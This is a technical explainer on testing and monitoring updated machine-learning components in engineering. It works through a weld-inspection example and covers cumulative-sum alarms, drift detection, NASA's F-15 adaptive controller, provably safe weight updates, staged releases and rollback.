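The same problem appears more slowly when developers reuse one test set for years. Suppose the yard tests a candidate, sees that it misses six cracks, adds images of similar cracks to the training data and tests again on the same images as before. After several rounds, the developers have fitted the network to the test set, even though they never trained it on the test images. Its test score keeps rising, but its performance on new welds may not improve.

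When developers test many candidates, one that is worse than the tolerance allows can pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested each at the 5% level on the same set of cases. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of the trials. When they made each test 100 times stricter (0.05%), this fell to 3.0%. Developers can also test candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first that fails, or use separate data to choose a single candidate and test only that one.

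Under their procedure, a failed test ends the attempt and the current version stays in use. To test a repaired candidate, developers need either new test data or a plan for repeated testing that they wrote beforehand.

Reusing test cases requires a stricter test when each new version depends on earlier results, a problem that fresh cases avoid. If the developers choose among four candidates at every update, there are 256 possible histories by the fourth update. Usama and Qadir calculate that covering them all would require a test 256 times stricter, in addition to a correction for the number of updates.

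New radiographs of cracked welds are harder to get than new radiographs of sound ones. A yard with 200 stored cracks could seal 100 for final tests and use the rest for development, but even all 200 were too few to detect a two-point loss. The least bad option is probably to use the sealed cracks only for rare, important decisions and to add every new crack to the sealed set until it is large enough to detect such a loss.

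### Many small losses

Quality can decline over repeated updates even when every test result is correct. Suppose the installed network finds 90% of cracks and the yard tolerates a loss of up to 2 percentage points at each update. After five updates, each just within the tolerance, the network could find barely more than 80%, and the yard would miss nearly twice as many cracks as before. Researchers in medical regulation call this kind of decline bio-creep.

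Balachandran deals with part of the problem by dividing a total error allowance among all future audits, giving later ones less, so that the chance of ever making a false approval stays below 5%. The tenth audit would need roughly twice as many labels as the first. The guarantee covers only losses larger than the tolerance, so it does not rule out bio-creep, although he says it does. Ten correct approvals with a tolerance of 1 point can still add up to a loss of almost 10 points.

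Zhang and colleagues mention two simple safeguards but tested neither. Developers can compare every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the incumbent, or set a total tolerance and subtract each loss from it. A yard that keeps its own files can easily use a fixed reference by running the originally approved network on the same cracks and refusing any candidate that scores more than 2 points below it.

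Unintended changes add up too. When Usama and Qadir applied four ordinary updates in a row, 19% of Qwen's answers and 41% of Llama's differed from the original model's in areas that no update was declared to change. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. The guaranteed limit on total change is the sum of the limits for each update, so at 5% each it reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules anything out.

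### Tomorrow's cases

All of these tests assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. Balachandran checked how DISCERN performs when they do not. Its interval almost never missed the true difference under stable conditions, but it did so in 6.4% of runs with gradual drift in the inputs and in 15.9% with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to about 0.01% and 6.5% of the restarted intervals, but each restart discards the earlier evidence.

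If the mix of familiar cases changes after testing, the share of cases with an unintended change can rise only by a limited amount. Usama and Qadir show that if, for example, no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, that share can at most triple. The same reasoning applies to the disagreement rate. Neither limit holds if new kinds of case appear, because the test contained none.

All four studies of these methods are preprints from 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly in simulation, BRIDGE has been tried only on tabular data, and the envelope study used language models on benchmark questions. None of the studies tested a component that performs a safety function.

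Their tolerances are also far too large for that. Most of the results allow a loss or a change in 1% to 5% of cases. If a protective function may fail only once in 1,000 demands, it takes about 3,000 representative cases with no disagreements just to show that two versions disagree less often than that.

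## How is a loss noticed in service when the right answers come late or never?

During an acceptance test, the yard knows which welds are cracked. In service, the network classifies a radiograph, and nobody learns whether it was right unless an inspector checks the weld or the weld later leaks. A monitor can estimate the error rate if the yard gets correct labels for some welds, but otherwise it can only look for signs that the rate may have changed.

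### Adding up the errors

Suppose a network's error rate was 5% at approval, and the yard wants an alarm if it rises to 10%. Comparing each month with the last is a poor method, because one month's sample is small and the comparison throws away everything before it. The cumulative-sum test, which dates from the 1950s and the control of factory production, carries the evidence forward. It keeps a score that starts at zero. Each labelled case changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at a 10% error rate than at 5%:

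wrong answer: ln(0.10 / 0.05) = +0.693

right answer: ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

The score never goes below zero, so years of good results cannot offset a recent loss. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 7.

At a 5% error rate, the average change per case is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.017, which keeps the score near zero. At 10%, it is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = +0.0207, so the score needs about 7 / 0.0207 ≈ 340 labelled cases to reach the alarm. (The exact average is nearer 300, because the score cannot fall below zero on the way.)

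If inspectors verify only one output in twenty, collecting 340 labelled cases requires 6,800 outputs. A yard that takes 200 radiographs a week would need about eight months to produce that many, and in that time the network would make about 340 more errors than at the old rate.

A lower alarm level detects a loss sooner but causes more false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, cite a guarantee from the statistician Lorden. For this test, it means that while the error rate stays at 5%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e⁷ ≈ 1,097 labelled cases. The actual average here is much higher, at roughly 90,000.

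| Alarm level | Guaranteed average wait for a false alarm | Approximate actual wait | Delay in noticing 10% | Delay in outputs, one in twenty verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 labelled cases | 12,000 | 240 labelled cases | 4,800 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 90,000 | 340 | 6,800 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 660,000 | 440 | 8,700 |

Raising the alarm level by one point multiplies the guaranteed wait before a false alarm by 2.7 and adds only about 48 labelled cases to the delay in detecting a loss. Making false alarms rare therefore takes fairly few extra labelled cases, and the main difficulty is getting the labels.

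The same monitor detects larger losses sooner, needing only about 73 labelled cases if the error rate jumps to 20%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a similar result for a more general test, in which the expected delay depends inversely on the rise in error. If the error rate rises only to 7%, the score still drifts downwards on average, so the alarm might not come for a very long time. A yard that cares about a two-point loss has to replace the 10% in the test with a lower figure and accept a longer delay.

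### A test that needs fewer assumptions

The cumulative-sum test requires both error rates to be specified in advance, and the yard may not know either well. Running an ordinary significance test instead, every time new labels arrive, would cause too many false alarms, just as repeated checking causes wrong approvals in acceptance tests.

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid both problems by comparing two limits on the error rate. At approval, developers use a labelled sample to calculate the highest error rate the component could plausibly have. In service, the monitor calculates the lowest plausible error rate so far, using a confidence sequence, as DISCERN does. It raises an alarm when the lower limit from service exceeds the upper limit from approval by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen figure, such as 5%, whatever form the drift takes.

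The upper limit from approval makes the test less sensitive. In one of their simulations, which used 1,000 labelled cases, this limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance added another 5 points. A yard with the same margins and a measured rate of 5% would set its alarm threshold at 12.5%, so a rise to 10% would almost certainly go unreported.

The method also becomes slower to detect a decline the longer the component has worked well, because it tracks the average error rate since the component entered service. Suppose the network has a 5% error rate for 10,000 labelled cases and then worsens to 10%. The average does not pass 7% until about 6,700 more cases have been labelled. The remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. Some false alarms then become inevitable in the long run, and the guarantee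 instead covers the average wait before one occurs. The cumulative-sum test does much the same by resetting to zero.

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, but the alarm then comes late too. Late labels can also mislead, because a bad weld may leak within weeks while a good one takes years to confirm. The first labels from any batch will therefore mostly record the component's errors. The yard can avoid a false alarm by comparing batches at the same age, for example by counting leaks in the first twelve months of service.

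### Making a few labels go further

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with many that a second model produces. In its basic form, their estimate is:

error rate = (error on unchecked cases, by the second model's labels) + (true error on checked cases − error on the same cases by the second model's labels)

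Suppose a second model labels 2,000 unchecked radiographs, and the weld network disagrees with 8% of those labels. Inspectors also check the network's results on 100 other welds and find 9 errors, while the second model's labels for the same welds would have shown 7. The second model therefore understates the error rate by about 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 10%.

If the second model is good, the correction varies little from sample to sample, so the estimate is more precise than one from the 100 inspected welds alone and the alarm can come sooner. If it is poor, detection is no faster and may even be slower, but the limit on false alarms still holds. The researchers tried the method on image classifiers, language models and a radio receiver that corrects distorted signals, and report earlier detection than with existing methods.

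The checked cases must be drawn at random from the same stream as the unchecked ones. If inspectors check only the welds that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for all the others.

### Watching the inputs

A monitor with no labels can compare current inputs with those at approval. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. At each value, it compares the share of old readings below that value with the share of new readings below it, then takes the largest gap. If half the plates were thinner than 20 mm at approval and only a quarter are now, the gap is at least 25 percentage points.

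Input tests are cheap and fast, and can pick up a faulty X-ray detector on its first day, long before any weld leaks. But the changes they measure are often harmless, and with thousands of readings they also flag shifts far too small to matter.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show that visible changes in the inputs are a poor predictor of harm. They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then blurred some test images, drew zigzags across others and moved the digits sideways in a third group. All three changes were visible, but only the sideways shift, arguably the mildest to the human eye, consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to verify some cases but a weak reason to retrain.

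### Using the component's own confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If a network's chosen answers have an average probability of 93% over 1,000 radiographs, about 930 of those answers should be right. A monitor can track this average each week and raise an alarm when it drops.

The estimate is sound only if the network is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% probability are right. Developers can check this at approval. But after the inputs change, a network may be just as confident and wrong far more often, and checking for that takes labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues make this objection to label-free monitoring in general, saying that its guarantees depend on assumptions about calibration that are hard to validate. It also usually needs a large number of cases.

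### Comparing two models

Disagreement between two models gives firmer information. If they give different answers for the same radiograph, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The incumbent and candidate in the invented weld test disagreed on 4.58% of radiographs. If that figure rose to 20%, at least one network would be wrong on 10% or more of the radiographs, and the yard would know this without inspecting any welds.

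Agreement between two models proves much less than disagreement, because networks trained on mostly the same images tend to make the same mistakes. The second model is more useful if it was trained on different data or uses a different kind of measurement, such as ultrasound.

### Checking against physics

For a surrogate model, an engineer can get ten labels overnight by running the full simulation on ten randomly chosen brackets. Other checks need less computation and can reject some answers outright. For instance, the forces in a bracket have to balance the load, and the flow into a pipe junction has to equal the flow out.

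When a component has no such reference, engineers may still be able to calculate how well it should be performing. Borth and colleagues do this for an automated vehicle's camera using a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The net links rain, lens scratches, image contrast and noise to the chance of detecting a pedestrian. They estimated the detector's probabilities from experiments in a driving simulator and on annotated video.

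The monitor compares the detection rate with the rate expected in the current conditions. In one example, detection was too low even though the rain was acceptable and the lens had no severe scratches. The net inferred that more than 53% of the images had too low a signal-to-noise ratio, which suggested a problem with the lens or the signal processing. If the images are good enough and detection is still low, the neural network is the suspected cause.

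Borth and colleagues also use hindsight to get a kind of label. If the camera detects a pedestrian 10 metres away, that person was presumably there at 20 metres too, and the monitor can check whether the camera should have detected them sooner. This check misses pedestrians whom the camera never detects. A drop in the total number detected might reveal those losses, but it could also mean that the streets were emptier, so Borth and colleagues suggest comparisons across a fleet of vehicles.

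### Losses that leave no trace

Some losses cannot be detected without labels. Suppose two yards use the same frozen network on the same mix of radiographs. In the second yard, a change in the steel supplier's heat treatment has made the plate more brittle, so pores of a size that used to be safe now start cracks. The pores look the same as before, so this is concept drift without data drift.

Any given radiograph is equally likely to turn up in either yard. The network is frozen, so it gives the same answers with the same confidence in both. An older version running alongside it disagrees with it equally often in both, and a physical calculation based on the radiographs gives the same results. A monitor that uses only these quantities therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm in either yard. If the yards set it to raise a false alarm in 1% of months, it will also raise an alarm in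 1% of months at the yard with the brittle steel.

A better algorithm cannot help, because the data contain no difference to find. The yard could start measuring the toughness of the steel, but someone would first have to suspect that toughness mattered. Otherwise, the loss shows only when the component's outputs are compared with the right answers. If an undetected loss could hurt someone, the yard needs to keep verifying a planned sample of cases, even when no other monitor shows a problem.

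### How many cases to verify

One way to choose the sample size is to start from the longest acceptable delay. If the yard wants to notice a rise from 5% to 10% within 2,000 outputs, and the test needs about 340 labels, it has to verify about one output in six (340 / 2,000).

The sample also has to include welds that the network passed as safe. Inspectors look at the welds it flags because someone has to decide on the repair, but the missed cracks are among the welds it passes. In the invented test, the incumbent flagged 670 of 10,000 radiographs, and 180 of those welds were cracked. It passed the other 9,330, including 20 with cracks. If the number of missed cracks doubled to 40, the network would flag 650 welds, 160 of them cracked, and the share of flagged welds with cracks would fall only from 27% to 25%. Few people would notice that drop, and a month in which the welders made fewer cracks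 would look the same.

Among the welds the network passed, the share with cracks has about doubled, from 1 in 467 to 1 in 234, but the change is hard to measure. A cumulative-sum test with its alarm set at 7 would need inspections of about 8,500 passed welds to detect it, which is nearly all of them. A smaller random sample can set an upper limit on the cracked share. If inspectors check n randomly chosen passed welds and find no cracks, the share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so finding none in 600 would put it below about 1 in 200.

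The yard can learn more from each inspection by sampling unevenly. It might inspect the 500 passed welds with the highest predicted probability of a crack, plus one in twenty of the rest, about 940 in total. Each missed crack found in the second group would then count as twenty in the estimate. The yard has to keep inspecting the second group even if it rarely finds a crack there, because only those inspections could reveal cracks in welds that the network passed with confidence.

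Test pieces with known cracks are another source of labels. If the network's miss rate on them rises from 10% to 20%, a cumulative-sum test needs only about 160 pieces to reach the alarm. A technician has to radiograph the pieces again with the current detector and software, because a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same stored image. The new images can reveal an ageing detector or a changed compression setting, but not a new kind of crack that none of the pieces contains, so they cannot replace the sample from production.

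Inspectors auditing the network should judge each weld before seeing the network's answer. An inspector who knows that the network passed a weld may look less carefully and repeat the network's mistakes.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas in a medical system, which it tests in simulation. At each round, the system decides separately whether a retrained candidate may enter service and whether the version already in service is still safe. It evaluates candidates on a fixed set of labelled cases that is never used for training, and the version in service on each new batch of data.

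The first test used hospital records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It ran for 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10. The fixed set held 4,067 of the 20,336 patients. The monitor's drift score was the share of 34 measurements whose distribution had changed significantly, according to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

| Round | New data | Drift score | Alarm for the version in service |
|---|---|---|---|
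| 0–5 | Real records from one hospital | 0.000 | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.412 | No, but the candidate needed extra monitoring |
| 7 | Clean records from the first hospital | 0.000 | No |
| 8 | 100 records with grossly distorted values | 1.000 | Yes |
| 9 | Clean records from the first hospital | 0.029 | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with added noise and many false labels | 1.000 | Yes |

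Artificial corruption set off both alarms, and it was so severe that almost any monitor would have caught it. There were no false alarms in rounds 0 to 5, but six rounds are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39% per round. In round 8, the version in service failed on the same batch that set off the drift alarm, so the alarm gave no early warning for that version, although Afdideh and colleagues claim that AEGIS consistently detected drift before performance visibly fell.

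In round 7, the drift score was zero, yet the retrained candidate detected 70.2% of sepsis cases in the fixed set, against 72.3% for the first approved version. The labelled cases revealed a loss that the input test could not detect, and AEGIS sent the candidate for human review.

In the second test, the model outlined brain tumours in scans, and a score of 1 meant that its outline matched the expert's exactly. AEGIS raised an alarm whenever the average score on a new batch was lower than on the batch before. This happened in rounds 3, 5 and 9. In round 3, the score had fallen from 0.748 to 0.745. Each batch had 200 patients, who differed so much that chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.03 from one batch to the next. All three falls were within the range expected from chance. If nothing ever changed, this rule would still raise an alarm in about half of all rounds.

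An engineering team could also separate the two decisions, keep a fixed labelled set and write down every limit in advance. It would need its own limits, because those given by Afdideh and colleagues are, in their words, only illustrative. The input alarm needs more than 90% of the measurements to shift, but one failed sensor in a plant with 34 would score 0.03. A score of 0.80 would not trigger anything either, because minor drift ends at 0.70 and major drift starts at 0.90.

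They also propose keeping older versions running in the background and watching for a rise in disagreement between versions, mainly to catch tampered training data. They have not tested this yet.

### What NIST lists as unsolved

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) is a survey published by the US standards agency NIST, based on three workshops and 87 papers. It mainly covers generative AI, which produces text or images, but according to the survey, the concepts also apply to other kinds of machine learning.

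Rao and colleagues list five problems in checking whether a system still works as intended. Practitioners struggle to detect drift and falling performance. Good labelled data are often missing because labels arrive late, cost too much or never come. There is no settled way to set the baseline performance or the deviation that should trigger action. Organisations find it hard to keep tracking a system for years, and they lack systematic tools for comparing models.

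Some of the survey's open questions have at least partial answers for a component with one narrow task. Workshop participants asked how often to monitor. A sequential test can use each label as it arrives, so the practical question is how many labels to pay for. Participants also asked how to balance automated and human checks. One answer is the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, which uses machine labels in bulk and corrects them with human labels. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, which can lead to alarms like the tumour one, raised over a fall of 0.003.

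Statistics will not settle the organisational questions. Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should do the monitoring and whether its extent should depend on risk. One said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor had found an anomaly. A yard has to settle that before it switches the monitor on, because an alarm gives no protection if nobody has the authority to act on it.

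## How can the harm from an unnoticed loss be limited?

Monitoring can take months to reveal a loss, and some losses never show up without labels. Engineers therefore also limit in advance the damage a component can do if it gets worse. They can restrict what its outputs may do, how far an update may change it, how much work a new version handles at first, and how much depends on its answer alone.

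### A monitor with a fallback

Suppose a learning component controls the valve that feeds gas into a tank. Nobody can verify the component completely, but engineers can thoroughly test a monitor that compares the tank's pressure with a fixed trip level, because it needs only a few lines of code. While the pressure is below the trip level, the component's commands go to the valve. When the pressure rises above that level, the monitor disconnects the component, and a simple fallback controller closes the valve. The component should stay disconnected until a person has found the cause, because otherwise the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

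The trip level has to leave enough time to recover:

trip level = safe limit − fastest rise × (time to detect + time to respond)

Suppose a tank must stay below 10 bar and its pressure can rise by 0.2 bar per second. If the monitor checks once a second and the valve takes 5 seconds to close, the pressure can keep rising for up to 6 seconds after it passes the trip level, so the trip level is 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 bar. A plant that runs best at 9 bar has to run at a lower pressure or be fitted with a faster valve.

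Needless switching is also a problem. If sensor noise pushes one reading in 1,000 over the trip level, the monitor will stop the feed three or four times an hour, and the operators will soon want to turn it off. Requiring three high readings in a row would reduce this to about once in 30 years if the errors were independent. But waiting two more seconds means the trip level has to be lowered to 8.4 bar, and a sensor fault that lasts several seconds would still stop the feed.

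A range check also misses wrong answers that look reasonable. "No anomaly" is a permitted answer for any weld, so a range check cannot catch a missed crack. For the surrogate model, an engineer could compare each stress estimate with a rough hand formula and run the full simulation if the two differ by more than 30%. An estimate that was 20% too low could still easily pass. In a set of templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide an autonomous system's monitor into three guards, which cover the system's environment, health and behaviour. Developers who use the template also have to justify the combination of guards.

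### The learning controller on NASA's F-15

In 2006, NASA began flying a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in the air. The aim was to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The rest of the research controller compared the aircraft's motion with a model of how it ought to respond to the stick, and it corrected any difference. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added further corrections to the controller's commands. Each correction was a weighted sum of a few inputs (seven for pitch), and the software adjusted the weights 80 times a second:

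change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × time step

G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weight back towards zero to limit its growth. The designers also capped the size of each weight and added a dead zone, which stopped the networks from learning from small errors. They set the dead zone 20% above the errors that moderately aggressive flying produced in a simulation of the healthy aircraft.

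The networks ran on a single processor with no backup. NASA was most concerned about a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that drives a control surface to its limit. The monitors therefore ran in the aircraft's four-channel flight control computers, where a fault in the networks' processor could not disable them.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain why the first monitor was inadequate. It watched quantities such as speed, acceleration and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if any left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the engineers considered the response unacceptable, but the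 monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed within its limit.

A floating limiter solved this by monitoring the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It places a window around the current command and lets the window drift slowly after it. Within the window, the command can change at any speed. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge, where it can move only as fast as the window drifts. The network then stops learning, and if the command stays at the edge for a set time (0.1 seconds in pitch), the flight computers disengage the network.

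In one simulated failure, the floating limiter's pitch window extended 52 deg/s² from its centre and drifted at 60 deg/s² per second. A hardover could therefore reach only about 52 + 60 × 0.1 = 58 deg/s² in the 0.1 seconds before the network was disengaged. A separate outer limit of 300 deg/s² disengaged the network immediately. In the pitch hardover test, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

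The limiter also caused needless switching. Larson and colleagues found that, in a few simulated manoeuvres, it disengaged the network almost as soon as the network engaged. This typically happened with the largest failures, when the network had the most to correct. The problem disappeared when they replaced the scripted stick movements with recordings of real pilots, who compensated for the damaged aircraft's behaviour. Bosworth reports that the only safety disengagements in flight came from very aggressive pilot inputs.

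In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report that they would have preferred to monitor the loads on the airframe directly, but their model of these loads needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They later concluded that the model would have been too inaccurate anyway. They used it on the ground instead, to rule out manoeuvres where a failure might overload the aircraft.

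### What improved and what got worse

One set of flights simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the F-15's pitch and roll control. With the left stabilator frozen, pulling the stick back made the aircraft roll more than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10, where anything below 4 is good. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for precise tracking.

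| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | A | 2 | – |
| Healthy | B | 2 | – |
| Frozen at its normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Frozen at its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° away | A | 3 | 2 |
| Frozen 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° away | A | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

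NASA had challenged the team to improve handling by one level, but these flights showed no consistent improvement. The pilots generally found the pitch response better. In one of pilot A's flights, learning reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and he said the aircraft felt less sluggish. But pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft swinging.

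Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a single weight. The pitch network had learned to use roll commands to cancel an unwanted pitching motion, and this distorted the roll response. In their model of the aircraft, changing that weight, which was in the roll network, from −0.15 to −0.50 restored the normal roll response. The network never made this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to prevent harmful learning, but here it blocked the repair. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the repair but might have made the network too sensitive.

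The monitors apparently did not react to the oscillation either. They were built to stop large, sudden commands, and poor handling can develop without such commands.

Learning helped more when NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards (small wings near the front) responded to the angle of attack. For this failure, the gain margin is how much weaker the controller's response can get before the aircraft becomes unstable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, in the most severe case flown both with and without learning, the margin was about 18% without learning and 44% with it.

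However, the weights did not settle. When a pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre, the networks kept strengthening the controller's response. The aircraft followed the ideal model more closely, but its margin against instability at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warns that further learning could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule responded only to tracking errors, so a shrinking margin had no effect on it until the aircraft began to oscillate.

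*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, from a follow-up project by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, summarises the earlier flights in much the same way. The flights showed potential for better performance in the destabilised aircraft, little or no improvement with failed control surfaces, and a tendency to pilot-induced oscillations. They involved only two pilots and simulated damage, so they are weak evidence about how often such a controller would help in a real emergency.

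### Keeping an update inside a proven region

NASA's engineers chose the limits on the weights themselves, and nothing proved that every combination within those limits would fly well. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate limits that come with a proof. They look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region T around the current weights θ where every possible set of weights θ′ is good enough at the old task:

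for every θ′ in T: expected error of θ′ on the old task ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest acceptable error rate. The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. The software passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to find the range of outputs the network could produce for each test case. A case counts as an error if any output in that range is wrong. The software enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping the error rate within δ.

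Developers can then retrain the network on any data and by any method. After training, or after each training step, they project the new weights into the box by moving any weight outside its range to the nearest permitted value. This keeps the error rate on the old task at or below δ, even if the new data are mislabelled.

The two-weight model, which estimates stress as w₁ × load + w₂ × heating, shows how this works. Both weights start at 1, and the true stress in the heated bracket is 2. If the estimate for that bracket must stay between 1.8 and 2.2, a box that lets each weight range from 0.9 to 1.1 is enough. Training on the cold bracket would raise w₁ to 2, but the projection cuts it to 1.1. The model's estimate for the heated bracket is then 2.1, which is within the limits. But its estimate for the cold bracket is only 1.1, when the true stress is 2, so it has learned very little.

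Weights of 2 and 0 would be right for both brackets, but no acceptable box can include them, because a box that contained both these and the current weights would also contain weights of 2 and 1, which give 3 for the heated bracket. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also describe slanted regions called zonotopes, which can allow one weight to rise only as another falls.

The guarantee covers only cases that resemble the old task's data. It does not promise that the network will learn the new task, and it stops applying if the yard replaces its X-ray detector. It also depends on the number of test cases, N. To have 95% confidence in the limit, developers have to subtract a margin from the measured accuracy:

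margin = √(ln(1/0.05) / 2N)

With 200 radiographs of cracked welds, the margin is 8.7 percentage points. The yard's current model finds 90% of those cracks, so even an update that changed nothing could only be certified to find about 81%. The calculation also requires a random sample of cracks that were not used to choose the region. An update within a region based on overall accuracy could still miss more cracks, so the yard would need to keep the weights inside two regions, one for cracked welds and one for sound ones.

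The tests used small networks or changed only a small part of a large one. For handwritten digits, the network had two convolutional layers with eight channels each, plus one further layer. For photographs and text, only the last layer of the network changed. The calculated output ranges become too wide as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a large network may hardly be able to change.

Even in the small network, the limits made learning difficult. In one test on digits, a network confined to an ordinary region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights and used a small sample of the future data to choose which weights could still change, accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. None of the tests involved an engineering task. A yard could use the method on the last layer of its weld network, but the proof would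 replace only the check on old skills, so the yard would still have to test the new ones.

### Releasing a version in stages

A new version can first run in the background alongside the current one, as in DISCERN, so that its answers have no effect. This suits weld inspection because the network's answer does not change the weld.

Unseen running is much less informative for a controller. If the candidate would open the tank's valve a little wider, the pressure doesn't respond, because the incumbent moves the valve. The record may show an absurd command, but it cannot show an oscillation that would build up as the candidate reacted to the effects of its own commands. A simulation can include those reactions if it is accurate enough. NASA's was only partly accurate. Bosworth reports that the real F-15 was more stable than the model predicted, so the simulated damage was milder than planned.

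The next step is to give the candidate a small share of the real work. If an update has raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, and inspectors verify ten of the yard's 200 radiographs a week, the cumulative-sum test detects the increase after about 34 weeks (340 verified cases).

| Release | Candidate's radiographs before the alarm | Share verified | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the work at once | 6,800 | 1 in 20 | 340 |
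| A tenth of the work, same share verified | 6,800 | 1 in 20 | 340 |
| A tenth of the work, all ten inspections on it | 680 | 1 in 2 | 34 |

If inspectors verify the same share as before, a staged release only spreads the harm over a longer time, and the alarm takes more than six years to go off. The yard cuts the harm to a tenth by concentrating its inspections on the candidate, although the incumbent then goes unchecked for 34 weeks. The first stage should also include a representative sample of the yard's work, because a trial on thin plate alone, where mistakes may cost less, would not show how the candidate performs on thick plate.

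NASA also used stages in the F-15 flights. The team increased the simulated instability step by step and checked that the aircraft was controllable at each step, first without learning and then with it. By the time Bosworth wrote up the results, pilots had flown the most severe setting only without learning.

### When going back fails

If the candidate turns out to be worse, the yard can return to the incumbent, provided it kept a working copy. A working copy includes the weights, the alarm limits, the software that prepares the images and all the settings. If a supplier runs the model, the old version may no longer exist.

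An old version that is still intact may not work if its surroundings have changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from experience, mentions that a fix for a robot's grasp can stop working once someone replaces the gripper. Similarly, if the yard bought a new X-ray detector along with version 2, version 1 has never processed images like the ones it will now receive.

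A change in data format can be harder to notice. Suppose version 1 takes plate thickness in inches, and the yard switched its database to millimetres when it installed version 2. If the yard then goes back to version 1, the software will read a 20 mm plate as 20 inches thick. It may still give a plausible answer without an error message. The right answers may also have changed, for example because the client tightened the porosity limit while version 2 was in use.

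The yard should therefore test the old version on recent cases, as it would a new candidate, before an emergency forces a return to it. The yard can also keep the old version running in the background for a few months after the switch, which would reveal a format problem while there is still time to fix it.

Returning to the old version does not undo harm that the new one has already caused. Luo and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object that the robot has damaged. In the yard, welds that version 2 wrongly passed may already be inside a finished structure. If the yard recorded which version checked each weld, it can at least find the welds that version 2 passed and inspect them again.

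### Relying on more than one answer

The last limit is to require a second answer from something other than the component, such as a separate calculation or a human inspector. How much this helps depends on how often the second check fails in the cases where the first one has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose the weld network and an inspector each miss 10% of 200 cracks. If their failures were independent, they would both miss 1%, or two cracks. But suppose 20 of the cracks are faint, and the network and the inspector each miss half of the faint ones and 10 of the 180 clear ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but they will both miss about five of the faint cracks and about 0.6 of the clear ones, or 2.8% in all. This is nearly three times the 1% for independent failures, even though neither affects the other's judgement,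 because faint cracks are harder for both to detect.

Shared weaknesses can be much worse between two similar models. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, each of which was wrong on 21.7% of the images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 4.7%. But the copies disagreed on only 10.4% of the images, so both were wrong on at least 16.5%. The second copy could expose at most about a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

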